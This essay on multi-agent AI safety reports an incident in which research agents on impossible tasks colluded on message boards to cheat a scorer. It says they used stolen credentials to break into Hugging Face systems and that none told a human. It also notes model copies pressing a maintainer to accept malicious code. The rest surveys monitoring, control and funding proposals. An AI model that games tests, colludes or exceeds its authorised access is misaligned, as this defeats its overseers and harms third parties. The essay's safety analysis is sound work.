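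It is less certain whether the group also made its members more willing to do wrong. Several agents cited the others as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned that it should go on because the task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". In an example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead.

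Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, possibly because of strong peer pressure. However, participation was only about 20 per cent until one agent showed that a way in worked, so many may have joined because the attack had become useful. The agents were also a self-selected group, because they mostly found the board while looking for ways to cheat. METR had no comparison group of similar agents that had never seen the board, and could not run the research model to create one.

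Simple reward-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help others. Many of these volunteers believed the scorer would reject them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But one with a very large remaining budget also agreed after others urged it to. OpenAI thinks the agents worked together because it had trained its models to collaborate on shared tasks, and the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

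The agents sometimes restrained one another. When one asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, the agent that had found the stolen login details vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. Some agents refused to join the attack, but none told a human. In its search, METR found at most six agents that considered telling one, and they decided that it wasn't their task or that they had no obvious way to do it.

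### Four lessons, tested against the incident

Anderson draws four lessons from this and two other incidents. The first is that a group of individually safe agents can be unsafe. The break-in is an imperfect example, because many of the agents were already cheating before they met. Anderson says they may have been easy to influence because the group helped them justify what they were already doing. But the break-in does show that a group may be able to do much more harm than a test of one member would suggest.

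His second lesson is that misalignment can be correlated across copies of a model, so that when one goes wrong in a particular situation, many others do too. The break-in fits this well, because copies of one model facing similar problems arrived at similar solutions. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents later invented the same kind of mailbox, apparently without copying each other.

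Anderson distinguishes misalignment that spreads through messages from misalignment that a shared environment triggers in each agent separately. Both probably contributed to the break-in, since the agents read each other's posts and faced the same impossible tasks. Filtering messages would address only the first kind. The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs, and the model pressed a volunteer maintainer of public software to accept malicious code.

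The third lesson is that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals. Anderson gives three reasons.

- **Formation:** An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others.
- **Drift:** If members sometimes pick up new goals, the ambitious ones give them more reason to seek influence and so may spread further.
- **Selection:** If people or accidents keep breaking groups up, the groups that survive will be the more secretive and persistent ones, which Anderson expects to be more ambitious.

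The incident fits this argument poorly. The agents looked for help when they were stuck, as the formation argument predicts, but they were stuck because the test was faulty. They also recruited each other easily because they shared the goal of passing the test. An agent that wanted to take over a company would have to persuade others to want that too, so modest goals could spread more easily. Anderson accepts that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones.

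The agents' ultimate goal showed little sign of drift. Their methods became far more ambitious, and some agents began collecting access and tools for the group's general use, but they were still trying to get past a scorer. The return of the message board is weak evidence for selection. The old messages were gone, so the first group had not survived. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier boards. If models learn from such episodes, a tendency to form groups could pass from one group to the next even when no messages survive.

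Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is more worried about the next incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) felt that this incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more of its work. This was her personal view. Her scenario requires agents that want to stay hidden from people, but the agents in this incident mostly tried to fool a machine and seldom considered what a person might see.

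Anderson's fourth lesson is that developers must trade off cooperation, collusion and conflict. Training agents to work for a shared goal may make them defer to any group they meet. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution may lead agents to hide their work or claim credit for others' work. Competitive training may teach them to exploit each other. The agents in July showed more than one of these problems in the same week. They colluded against the test, and some ignored other agents' requests to stop blocking their work.

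OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original task. This could make agents less useful to legitimate teammates, unless they can learn to tell whether a request comes through a channel their principal has approved. Researchers could check whether the retrained agents still share what they know in hidden-profile tasks like Anthropic's.

### A failure of alignment or a failure of testing

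On one reading, better alignment of each agent would have prevented the break-in. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares training to a child's upbringing and deployment safeguards to police and prisons. OpenAI had removed those safeguards for this test, and the result suggested that the training had failed. The company's later experiments support this reading. The models' tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

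This reading supports research on how training produces reward-seeking, how to make agents stop when a task is impossible, and why agents that recognised wrongdoing did not refuse or report it. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones.

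The other reading is that tests of single agents could not have revealed what the group would do. *Safety's second way* argues that OpenAI neglected a known danger even after seeing it in its own systems, and that safety researchers then discussed the incident mainly as a warning about individual models. It calls for tests of whole groups, monitors that look for collusion, and ways for agents to report misbehaviour. A commenter on LessWrong worried that harmful coordination won't be obvious from any one agent's transcript, and that group behaviour will get harder to understand. This reading also supports research on how ideas spread between agents and when an agent should defer to its peers.

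A hypothetical calculation shows why both kinds of research matter. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a message board, independently of the others. A test of 1,000 separate agents would reveal this behaviour only 18 per cent of the time. But if the company then launched 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would start a board is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000 ≈ 98 per cent.

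If better alignment made the behaviour a hundred times rarer, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. With ten times as many agents, it would rise to 33 per cent. Better alignment therefore helps a great deal, but each agent must meet a stricter standard as the number of agents grows.

Single-agent tests could have revealed the cheating and the trespassing, and the agents were often explicit about both in their reasoning, so the claim that such tests could not have revealed the danger is too strong for this incident. But the tests could not have shown how far a discovery would spread or how many agents would act on it. The break-in also does not show that aligned agents can cause a disaster together, since these agents were plainly not doing what OpenAI wanted.

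An experiment could separate the two explanations. OpenAI has barred even its own researchers from using the research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the company has already given METR a version without the usual filters. Researchers could give copies of it impossible tasks in a sealed simulation of the internet. One group of agents would see no messages, a second would see only technical discoveries, and a third would see only reports that other agents had joined an attack. If the third group trespassed much more often than the first, peer influence would be a danger in its own right. If the agents without messages trespassed just as often as the others, research funding should go first to fixing the individual model.

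## Distributional AGI safety and the 2026 funding call

The agents that broke into Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so one company had the power to stop them, but nobody has that power over agents with thousands of different owners. In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind proposed safeguards for such groups. Six months later, Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the problem.

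### General intelligence as a network

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that it will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider another possibility, which they call patchwork AGI, where a network of agents can together do all of these tasks even though no single agent can.

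Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results.

They expect such networks to spread because specialised agents are often cheaper than the most capable model. Suppose the best model costs £10 per task, and specialists that cost £1 per task can handle 90 tasks out of 100. Sending each task to the cheapest agent that can do it costs £190 (90 × £1 + 10 × £10), compared with £1,000 for using the best model every time. Shared standards such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different developers exchange requests, make this division of labour easier.

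The danger is that a patchwork AGI might form unnoticed, since no developer would have built or tested the whole network. Its abilities might grow slowly, or jump when somebody released better software for assigning tasks. It could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs. They would recognise a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solved problems in a wide range of subjects that none of its members could solve alone.

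### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to deal with each other in markets designed for safety. They propose four layers of protection, reasoning that no layer has to be perfect if the layers fail for different reasons.

The design of the market is the main layer. The market would be separate from the open internet, the banks and the power grid, and anything going in or out would pass through monitored gates. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls this a permeable sandbox, and suggests that agents for high-risk industries might first have to prove themselves in a sealed one. A sealed market is safer but less useful, because agents inside it can't do things like order groceries. But every gate is a possible escape route, and a capable group of agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve what passes through. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage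 problem and do not claim to have solved it.

Fees inside the market would make harmful behaviour expensive. If one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for new information. A tiny tax on each interaction could also discourage agents from flooding each other with offers.

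Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more. This should work when the certified checks protect the customer, but customers have less reason to pay extra to protect strangers, which is the kind of safety that matters most for preventing extinction.

Circuit breakers would work like the trading halts that followed the flash crash. If transactions surged or one group of agents took an unusually large share of the computing power, the market would slow down the agents involved. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone understood the cause. Other rules would limit sudden growth in a group's abilities. For example, the market could bar agents that run code from directly calling agents that hold data, and it could quarantine agents whose test scores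 suddenly jumped.

The second layer sets conditions for entering the market. Each agent must be aligned, resist malicious instructions and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping is harder in a network because an agent may already have passed parts of its job to others, so the market would need to track those parts and stop them too.

The third layer is monitoring. Software would map which agents work together and look for a stable cluster gaining both resources and abilities. The alarm thresholds would be secret, because agents might otherwise stay just below them, as Critch and Krueger expected AI developers to do. Independent human overseers could investigate and intervene. Testers would attack groups of agents as well as single ones.

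The fourth layer, outside regulation, includes liability, insurance, international agreements and limits on how much computing power any group can accumulate. Insurers could refuse to cover agents without adequate safeguards, which would shut those agents out of any market that required insurance. The law could also treat a group of agents as a single entity, as it treats a company, so that a victim would not have to prove which agent was at fault.

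As with duplicate checkers, four layers protect much less if they can all fail at once. Tomašev and colleagues note that this could happen if powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself captured the central machinery their market needs.

### Identities, records and promises

Much of this plan depends on technical systems outside the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares these systems to traffic lights, which make roads safer without changing the drivers. The main tools have familiar equivalents.

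| Tool | What it does | Familiar equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity binding** | Links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it | A car's number plate |
| **Certification** | Lets others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | A restaurant's hygiene certificate |
| **Agent ID** | Identifies one running copy of an agent and links to its certificates | A staff pass |
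| **Oversight layer** | Lets a person intervene in an agent's actions | A manager's approval for large payments |
| **Commitment device** | Enforces an agreement between agents | A deposit |
| **Incident reporting** | Lets people and agents report harm | A complaint to a regulator |
| **Rollback** | Cancels or undoes an agent's action | A bank reversing a payment |

An agent's owner need not be publicly known. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action.

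Reputation is harder to build for agents than for people, because an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy. Attaching the record to the owner helps, provided the owner can't escape it by registering a new company.

Some of these tools are useful only if many people adopt them. An agent ID is useless at a shop that doesn't recognise it, but a company benefits from rollbacks as soon as it installs them. Rollbacks are a way to remedy harm, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm to be less mature.

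ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is trying to build the part that deals with agreements. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a plan for agents to make contracts with each other without a middleman. Some of these contracts would involve sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer today. For example, a delivery company's agent could pay the residents of a street 2p for a van's pollution. Other contracts are currently impossible, such as one in which a lender proves that it has erased a customer's financial history.

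ARIA is relying on cryptography and secure hardware. Cryptography can let one party check a claim without seeing the data behind it, but it is still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware, which isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, is practical now but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA believes it can make progress even with agents that are "stupid" and "misaligned", because a contract can be secure without relying on the goodwill of the parties who sign it.

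### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a bakery owner wants a forecast of next month's sales, and her agent hires another company's forecasting agent. Many of the necessary parts are still research projects, but the three proposals together suggest how the purchase would work.

The bakery's agent asks its owner what it may do and turns her answers into precise rules. It may spend up to £250 and share sales records but not customers' names, and the other side must erase the records afterwards. The agent then searches the market's register for forecasting agents and checks one candidate's ID, certificates, owner and past performance.

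The two agents agree on a price of £200 and on running the forecast on secure hardware. Before the work begins, the bakery places the £200 in escrow and the forecaster adds a bond. The forecaster's role in the market lets it read only the sales records, and a log that nobody can later alter records what it does.

A simple program can confirm that a file has arrived, but not that the forecast is good, so a separate AI judge compares the forecast with the contract. If the judge approves it, the forecaster receives its fee and gets its bond back. The hardware proves that the records are gone, and the bakery's agent reports to its owner in terms she can check.

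The bond has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a flaw in the hardware would let the forecaster copy the records and sell them for £300, with a 20 per cent chance of getting caught and losing both the fee and the bond *B*. Cheating doesn't pay if

0.2 × (200 + *B*) > 300,

so the bond must be more than £1,300, which is a lot for a £200 job. If the AI judge also wrongly condemned 1 per cent of honest work, an honest forecaster would lose about £15 per job on average. Better detection makes the system much cheaper. If the chance of catching a cheat were 80 per cent, any bond above £175 would be enough.

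If the forecast was fraudulent and the bakery had already ordered too much flour, a rollback might cancel the order before delivery. The log would help investigators trace the fault, and identity binding would identify a company the bakery could sue. But a rollback can't make leaked records secret again or undo the release of a virus. A bond can't deter the worst harms either, because nobody could post one large enough to cover them. The market has to prevent these harms by stopping the actions that would cause them.

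### Ten million dollars for four research areas

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced the funding call with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, supported by Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the call's four areas in detail.

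| Area | Example of a research problem |
|---|---|
| **Sandboxes and testbeds** | Showing when results from a simulation will hold in the real world |
| **The science of agent networks** | Predicting whether a group's abilities will jump as it grows |
| **Agent infrastructure** | Revoking the ID of an agent that somebody has copied or merged with another |
| **Oversight and control** | Detecting collusion when monitors can see only some of the messages |

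The funders especially emphasize testbeds, because without realistic ones researchers can't compare solutions to the other problems. They exclude work on simple games unless it includes a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, so a proof about two short programs in a prisoner's dilemma would not qualify by itself.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, to cover one or two years of work. The full $10 million would pay for ten grants of $1 million or about 33 of $300,000. Companies could take part in a project but not lead one.

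The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes "philanthropic fit" among its selection criteria. Applicants must identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Critch gave robustness and preference learning low scores for a similar reason. Businesses that want agents to shop for their customers have good reason to fund secure payments. They have less reason to fund a collusion detector, since collusion could raise their profits. Market operators also have less reason to fund circuit breakers, since they lose income whenever one halts trading.

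Applications closed on 8 August. The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026, but had apparently not done so by early December.

ARIA has separately backed Scaling Trust with nearly £50 million, several times the size of the joint call, and has begun funding projects. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an early project that studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own rules for dealing with one another. ARIA also plans to open an Arena in early 2027. This will be a physical space in Britain where agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will score points for finishing tasks and keeping to their security rules, while opposing teams try to make them break those rules.

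### Whether the network would come first

Tomašev and colleagues support the patchwork AGI hypothesis with an argument rather than an experiment, and part of that argument is out of date. They cited evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. By late 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Given a search engine and the ability to run code, one such model can write the financial report in their example by itself.

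Their point about cost explains why networks would spread, but it doesn't show that general intelligence would appear in a network first. In the £190 example, the network still relies on the £10 model for the hardest tasks. If that model can do all 100 tasks, the network is cheaper than using the model alone but no more general.

Experiments with groups of agents have had mixed results. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, groups did worse than one agent that had all the facts, while Shen and colleagues found that organisations of agents met business goals better than single agents. The hypothesis requires that groups can solve problems across many subjects that no member could solve alone, and neither study tested this.

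Differences in access are likely to last longer than differences in skill. Two equally capable agents may have access to different passwords, data or machines, like the office assistants that could leak salary records only by working together. The safeguards would therefore be useful even if a single system reached AGI first, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, because such a system would still have to deal with weaker agents, institutions and people. But if a single model reaches AGI first, testing it before release matters more than searching a network for signs of emerging general intelligence.

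### Whether safer markets would deepen dependence

Making agents safer to deal with encourages people to rely on them. Chan and colleagues expect better accountability to remove barriers to adoption, and ARIA wants tools that work without regular human intervention. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting agents became almost effortless, the agent economy could grow faster than the systems meant to keep it safe. One of ARIA's main goals is faster contracts. In Critch's production web scenario, companies abandon human suppliers because automated ones settle contracts faster.

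ARIA does address a different kind of dependence, on platforms. Without shared infrastructure, most agents might have to deal with each other through a few large platforms that could see everything and charge for access. Direct contracts between agents would weaken those platforms, but they wouldn't help people manage without agents. Chan and colleagues deliberately leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment.

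Circuit breakers would also protect people less as they came to depend more on agents. Even the full pause that Tomašev and colleagues propose would exempt essential activity. If agents ran a country's food distribution, their work would count as essential, so the breaker would not apply where a failure could do the most harm. Regular drills, in which people ran an essential service without agents for a day, would show whether a real shutdown was still possible.

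Another drawback of removing the middleman is that no court or platform can then refuse to enforce a harmful agreement. ARIA acknowledges that agents with cryptographic skills might form cartels against people. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have overseers who could block such a deal, but others would have an incentive to capture those overseers. Researchers will have to work out how much central control a market needs to stop collusion, and how to keep that control accountable.

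### What the funders left out

Projects under the call may not lobby or focus on advocating a particular policy or law. These restrictions probably do little harm, because a team that learns to detect collusion can still publish its method, and legislators can then require companies to use it. Critch hoped technical research would help in this way.

The call's more important exclusions are policy research with no technical element, AI that helps people cooperate, and work on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power. Schmidt Sciences says other channels already support some of the excluded topics. The exclusions still matter because who holds power is central to gradual disempowerment, and because detecting collusion achieves little if nobody has the authority to stop the agents involved. Most of the fourth layer in *Distributional AGI Safety* also falls outside the call, which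 the paper helped to inspire.

The funders also chose to strengthen existing standards such as A2A instead of replacing them, because they think established standards are hard to displace. They may be right, but Google created A2A and has an interest in its success. A funder with no such interest might be more willing to fund research on whether the standard should spread so quickly.

The call also excludes solutions that rely on one owner controlling every agent. The Hugging Face break-in began less than a month after the announcement, and every agent in it had the same owner. AI companies arguably should pay to monitor their own agents, but OpenAI ran that test with its monitors off even though it had strong reasons to use them. Groups of agents inside AI companies may also be more dangerous than groups with multiple owners, because they help build the next generation of AI systems.

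## Agendas centred on alignment, and how experts rank the risks

The $10 million call for multi-agent research adds to a field that mostly studies one AI system at a time. The best-known agendas in that field are about how a developer can make sure a powerful system is trying to do what it should, and how to limit the damage if it isn't.

### What the alignment agendas ask for

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, has two lines of defence against misaligned systems. The first is to train the system well. This gets harder when the system's work is too complicated for people to judge, so the plan relies on amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people evaluate AI. For example, if a system writes 10,000 lines of code, a second system could pick out the ten most suspicious lines for a programmer to check. The second line of defence is for cases where the training has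 failed. The developer limits what the system can access and monitors what it does.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (January 2025) lists problems for outside researchers. Most concern a model's capabilities, aims and reasoning, and how to oversee it when it knows more than its overseers. The list covers groups of agents near the end, under "Miscellaneous". Anthropic published its own multi-agent experiments a year and a half later, so a company's list is an imperfect guide to what it will study.

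The UK's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside research. The project covers how to build AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and how to prevent systems that do attempt them from succeeding. The institute invites work from economics and game theory as well as computer science, so a proof about collusion between two AI monitors might qualify, though a study of how automated companies compete would be harder to fit within the project's scope.

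The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people in Singapore, is broader. It divides technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. The third part also covers monitoring the wider population of AI systems and making society more resilient. The agenda thus includes societal questions, mostly as an outer layer of protection around individual systems.

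Much of this research would also help with multi-agent problems. A tool that reveals what one model is planning could also reveal that two models are planning something together. The agendas would help much less with problems that remain when every system works as intended, such as how rival companies could stop racing. Shah and colleagues leave those problems to others, which is reasonable only if others are working on them.

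### How the research effort is divided

Nobody publishes a complete breakdown of safety research by topic. The most useful count of papers is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Delaney, Guest and Williams. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, and didn't expect the companies' incentives to work on it to improve much. The same was true of two other areas.

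The other two areas were closer to alignment: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, and designing systems that are safe from the start. So a topic can be neglected even though it belongs to a well-funded field. The count is old, and companies have since published prominent work on deliberately misaligned models and on groups of agents. It also misses research that companies don't publish.

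Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on other AI safety work such as policy. These two categories don't correspond to alignment and societal problems, because some technical researchers study groups of agents and many policy staff work on misuse.

Public funding programmes give a different impression from the count of papers. The Alignment Project began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. In 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, nearly all of it on understanding, testing or controlling individual models. Together these come to roughly $75 million, about the same as the combined total for the joint multi-agent call ($10 million) and ARIA's Scaling Trust programme (nearly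 £50 million).

That comparison makes multi-agent research look better funded, relative to alignment, than it is. Much of ARIA's money is for making contracts between agents secure, which is a small part of the problem. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, which is probably the largest item. And equal spending wouldn't show that the two fields were equally neglected, since one may need more.

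### The case for aligning AI systems first

Nearly every proposal for governing AI assumes that somebody can control it. A government that signs a treaty limiting its military AI must be able to make that AI respect the limit. A constitution that a citizens' assembly writes for a chatbot has no effect if training fails to instil it. Even the market that Tomašev and colleagues designed for groups of agents admits only agents that are individually aligned.

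Misaligned systems would also weaken the institutions meant to contain them. A court can fine a company, but not a program that has copied itself onto computers the company doesn't own. If inspectors rely on AI to read a developer's records, and that AI helps the developer's systems escape notice, the inspection may be worse than none because it reassures people. Bad institutions seem easier to repair when AI is aligned. People might still suffer under them, but the AI systems would carry out a reform if someone with authority ordered it.

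A second reason to prioritise alignment is that aligned systems could do much of the remaining work. They could draft treaties, look for loopholes in them and warn ministers when a policy would leave the public without bargaining power. A misaligned adviser might do these tasks equally well but leave a loophole it could exploit. On this view, a year of alignment work now would also make possible many years of AI labour on the other problems, whereas spending that year on institutions may produce plans that better AI advisers would later discard.

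Alignment questions are also easier to pose precisely, and researchers tend to make more progress when they can tell whether they are making any. A company that changes how it trains a model can find out within weeks whether the model cheats less on impossible tasks. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on whether votes would still influence governments in an economy without human workers.

Finally, a takeover by a misaligned system might happen quickly and leave no second chance, whereas a slow loss of influence would give people time to notice and respond. This is a reason to work on the fast danger first even if the slow one is just as large.

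Some of these points do more than others to put alignment ahead. Suppose misalignment causes a catastrophe with probability *m*, and that if it doesn't, a failure of society causes one with probability *s*. The chance of avoiding both is

(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*).

If *m* is 50 per cent and *s* is 20 per cent, the chance of survival is 40 per cent. Lowering *m* by ten points raises it to 48 per cent, while lowering *s* by ten points raises it only to 45, because *m* started out larger. If the two numbers were swapped, research on society would have the larger effect by the same margin. Survival requires a tolerable society as well as alignment, so showing that it requires alignment isn't enough to give alignment research priority.

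AI advisers can break the tie. Suppose the alignment research that cuts *m* to 40 per cent also cuts *s* to 15 per cent, because people have better advice. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes rises to 51 per cent. If the research instead brings forward the release of powerful systems and raises *s* to 35 per cent, the chance falls to 39 per cent, slightly worse than without the research. Christiano expected something like the first effect, while Critch feared the second.

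The point about precision is strongest for well-defined problems that are unprofitable to solve, such as detecting a model that behaves well only while its developer is testing it. It is weaker when a solution would improve companies' products, because they may then solve the problem themselves.

### Whether alignment can be solved, and whether it would be enough

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, the computer scientist Großmann (2026) argues against the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and then move on. As an example of this idea, he quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until somebody solves alignment. He claims that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody could guarantee it even if it had one, and that even guaranteed alignment wouldn't prevent serious harm.

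The first claim is mostly about "human values", which differ between people and change over time. It has less force against alignment in Christiano's narrow sense. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later did great harm, anyone who judged alignment by results would have to call the system misaligned in hindsight. He rightly objects to this, but Christiano's definition already avoids the problem because it depends only on what the system was trying to do.

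One part of the claim, that AI systems can change what people want, does apply to the narrow definition. Someone who lets an assistant choose her news, her purchases and eventually her job may come to approve of its choices partly because of its influence. The assistant would then be doing what she wants, but it would have partly shaped the wants used to judge its alignment. Großmann calls this performative target shift. Alignment researchers and those who study gradual disempowerment both face this problem.

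To support the second claim, he collects proofs that verifying some kinds of AI system is extremely hard. For some, no procedure can always determine whether the system will behave as specified on every possible input. For others, a procedure exists but may be far too slow to use. He also cites practical failures, including a finding that models trained on texts describing safety tests refused harmful requests more often on those tests, which suggests that a model can learn to look safer than it is.

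Großmann acknowledges that the proofs concern the worst case. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but it is easy to see that a program that counts down from ten will. Engineers deal with such limits by building things they can check. Alignment researchers could try to do the same, although the scale of training makes today's language models very hard to check.

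Großmann answers that even rare failures add up, as they do in Critch's calculation about a million operations. How much this matters depends on the worst that a single failure can do. A hundred bad restaurant recommendations are a nuisance, but if AI systems try a hundred times to disable a company's monitoring, one attempt might succeed. So the argument supports limiting what any one system can do, which is already the second line of defence in Google DeepMind's plan.

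The lack of a guarantee also counts against his own proposals that society continuously monitor the effects of AI and become more resilient. One of the results he cites is that no procedure can always tell whether a sufficiently complex system's next action will cause harm, and this limit applies to government agencies as much as to AI companies. Nobody can prove that a regulator will act in time either. If resilience is still worth pursuing despite being imperfect, then alignment is too.

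The third claim is the best supported, although Großmann's evidence is uneven. In one study he cites, each agent has a default opinion and counts as aligned if it acts on that opinion. When the agents also tend to conform to each other, the whole population can end up holding the opposite opinion. In another, agents shared a cooperative goal but began to pursue conflicting goals once they could talk in private. Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that its agents were perfectly aligned before they met. Shen and colleagues' organisations, which he also cites, behaved much better in two of three settings with a newer model.

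The proof by Sourbut and colleagues is stronger evidence because it does assume perfect alignment. It shows that alignment alone can't guarantee safety.

Some of Großmann's examples involve no interaction between AI systems. A small group of hackers might give up on an unfamiliar target, but an AI assistant could help them get in by explaining the target's design, interpreting its error messages and helping adapt existing code, perhaps without doing anything objectionable at any step. Some institutions also rely on certain tasks taking effort. A planning office can deal with a few dozen handwritten objections, but not with 50,000 that AI has written for real residents who each asked for one.

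Großmann doesn't show that alignment research should get less money, because he doesn't compare what it would achieve with what other work would achieve. He says that alignment research has value, but that waiting for a complete solution could delay measures people need now. That is a sound objection to doing only alignment research. It backfires as an objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because a ban that lasts until alignment is solved would be permanent if alignment can't be solved.

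### What the International AI Safety Report covers

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned a series of scientific reports on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

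The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which roughly matches the older division into misuse, accidents and structure. Malicious use gets about 26 pages, malfunctions 13 and systemic risks 12. The section on losing control of AI systems, where misalignment matters most, takes up eight of the malfunction pages. Measured crudely by page count, systemic risks get somewhat more attention than loss of control.

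The systemic risks it covers are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Both are among the starting points for gradual disempowerment, and the writing group included Douglas, Duvenaud and their critic Davidson. But the section on autonomy is largely about individuals, such as people who accept an AI system's answers without checking them, and people can stop checking answers without anyone losing control of a state. Interaction between AI agents has no section of its own. A reader who used the table of contents as a list of research priorities would therefore miss most of what the Cooperative AI Foundation is concerned with.

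Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The dilemma is worse for risks that grow slowly or arise only between systems. Unlike a scam, which leaves a victim who can complain, a gradual shift in who makes decisions leaves no single incident to investigate, so a report that summarises existing evidence will tend to contain less about it.

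### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI risks. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

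The study covered 24 risks over five years, to 2030. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, including "substantial", "severe" and "catastrophic". An expert who gave 15 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the average chances of catastrophe for five of the risks.

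| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with dangerous capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Power centralisation** | 18.0% | 11% |
| **Misalignment** | about 17% | 9% |
| **Competitive dynamics (racing)** | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 per cent or higher. With new measures by governments and companies, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5. Multi-agent risks and loss of human agency were not among the five, so each is between 5 and 10 per cent, as is misalignment, at 9 per cent.

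The differences between the leading risks are too small to rank them with confidence. The uncertainty range is 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralisation and 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competitive dynamics. Different people also rated different risks, because experts rated only the subjects they knew. For example, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 109 in multi-agent risks and 68 in competitive dynamics. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it.

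A separate question reduced this problem by letting every expert choose their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent.

### A catastrophe far short of extinction

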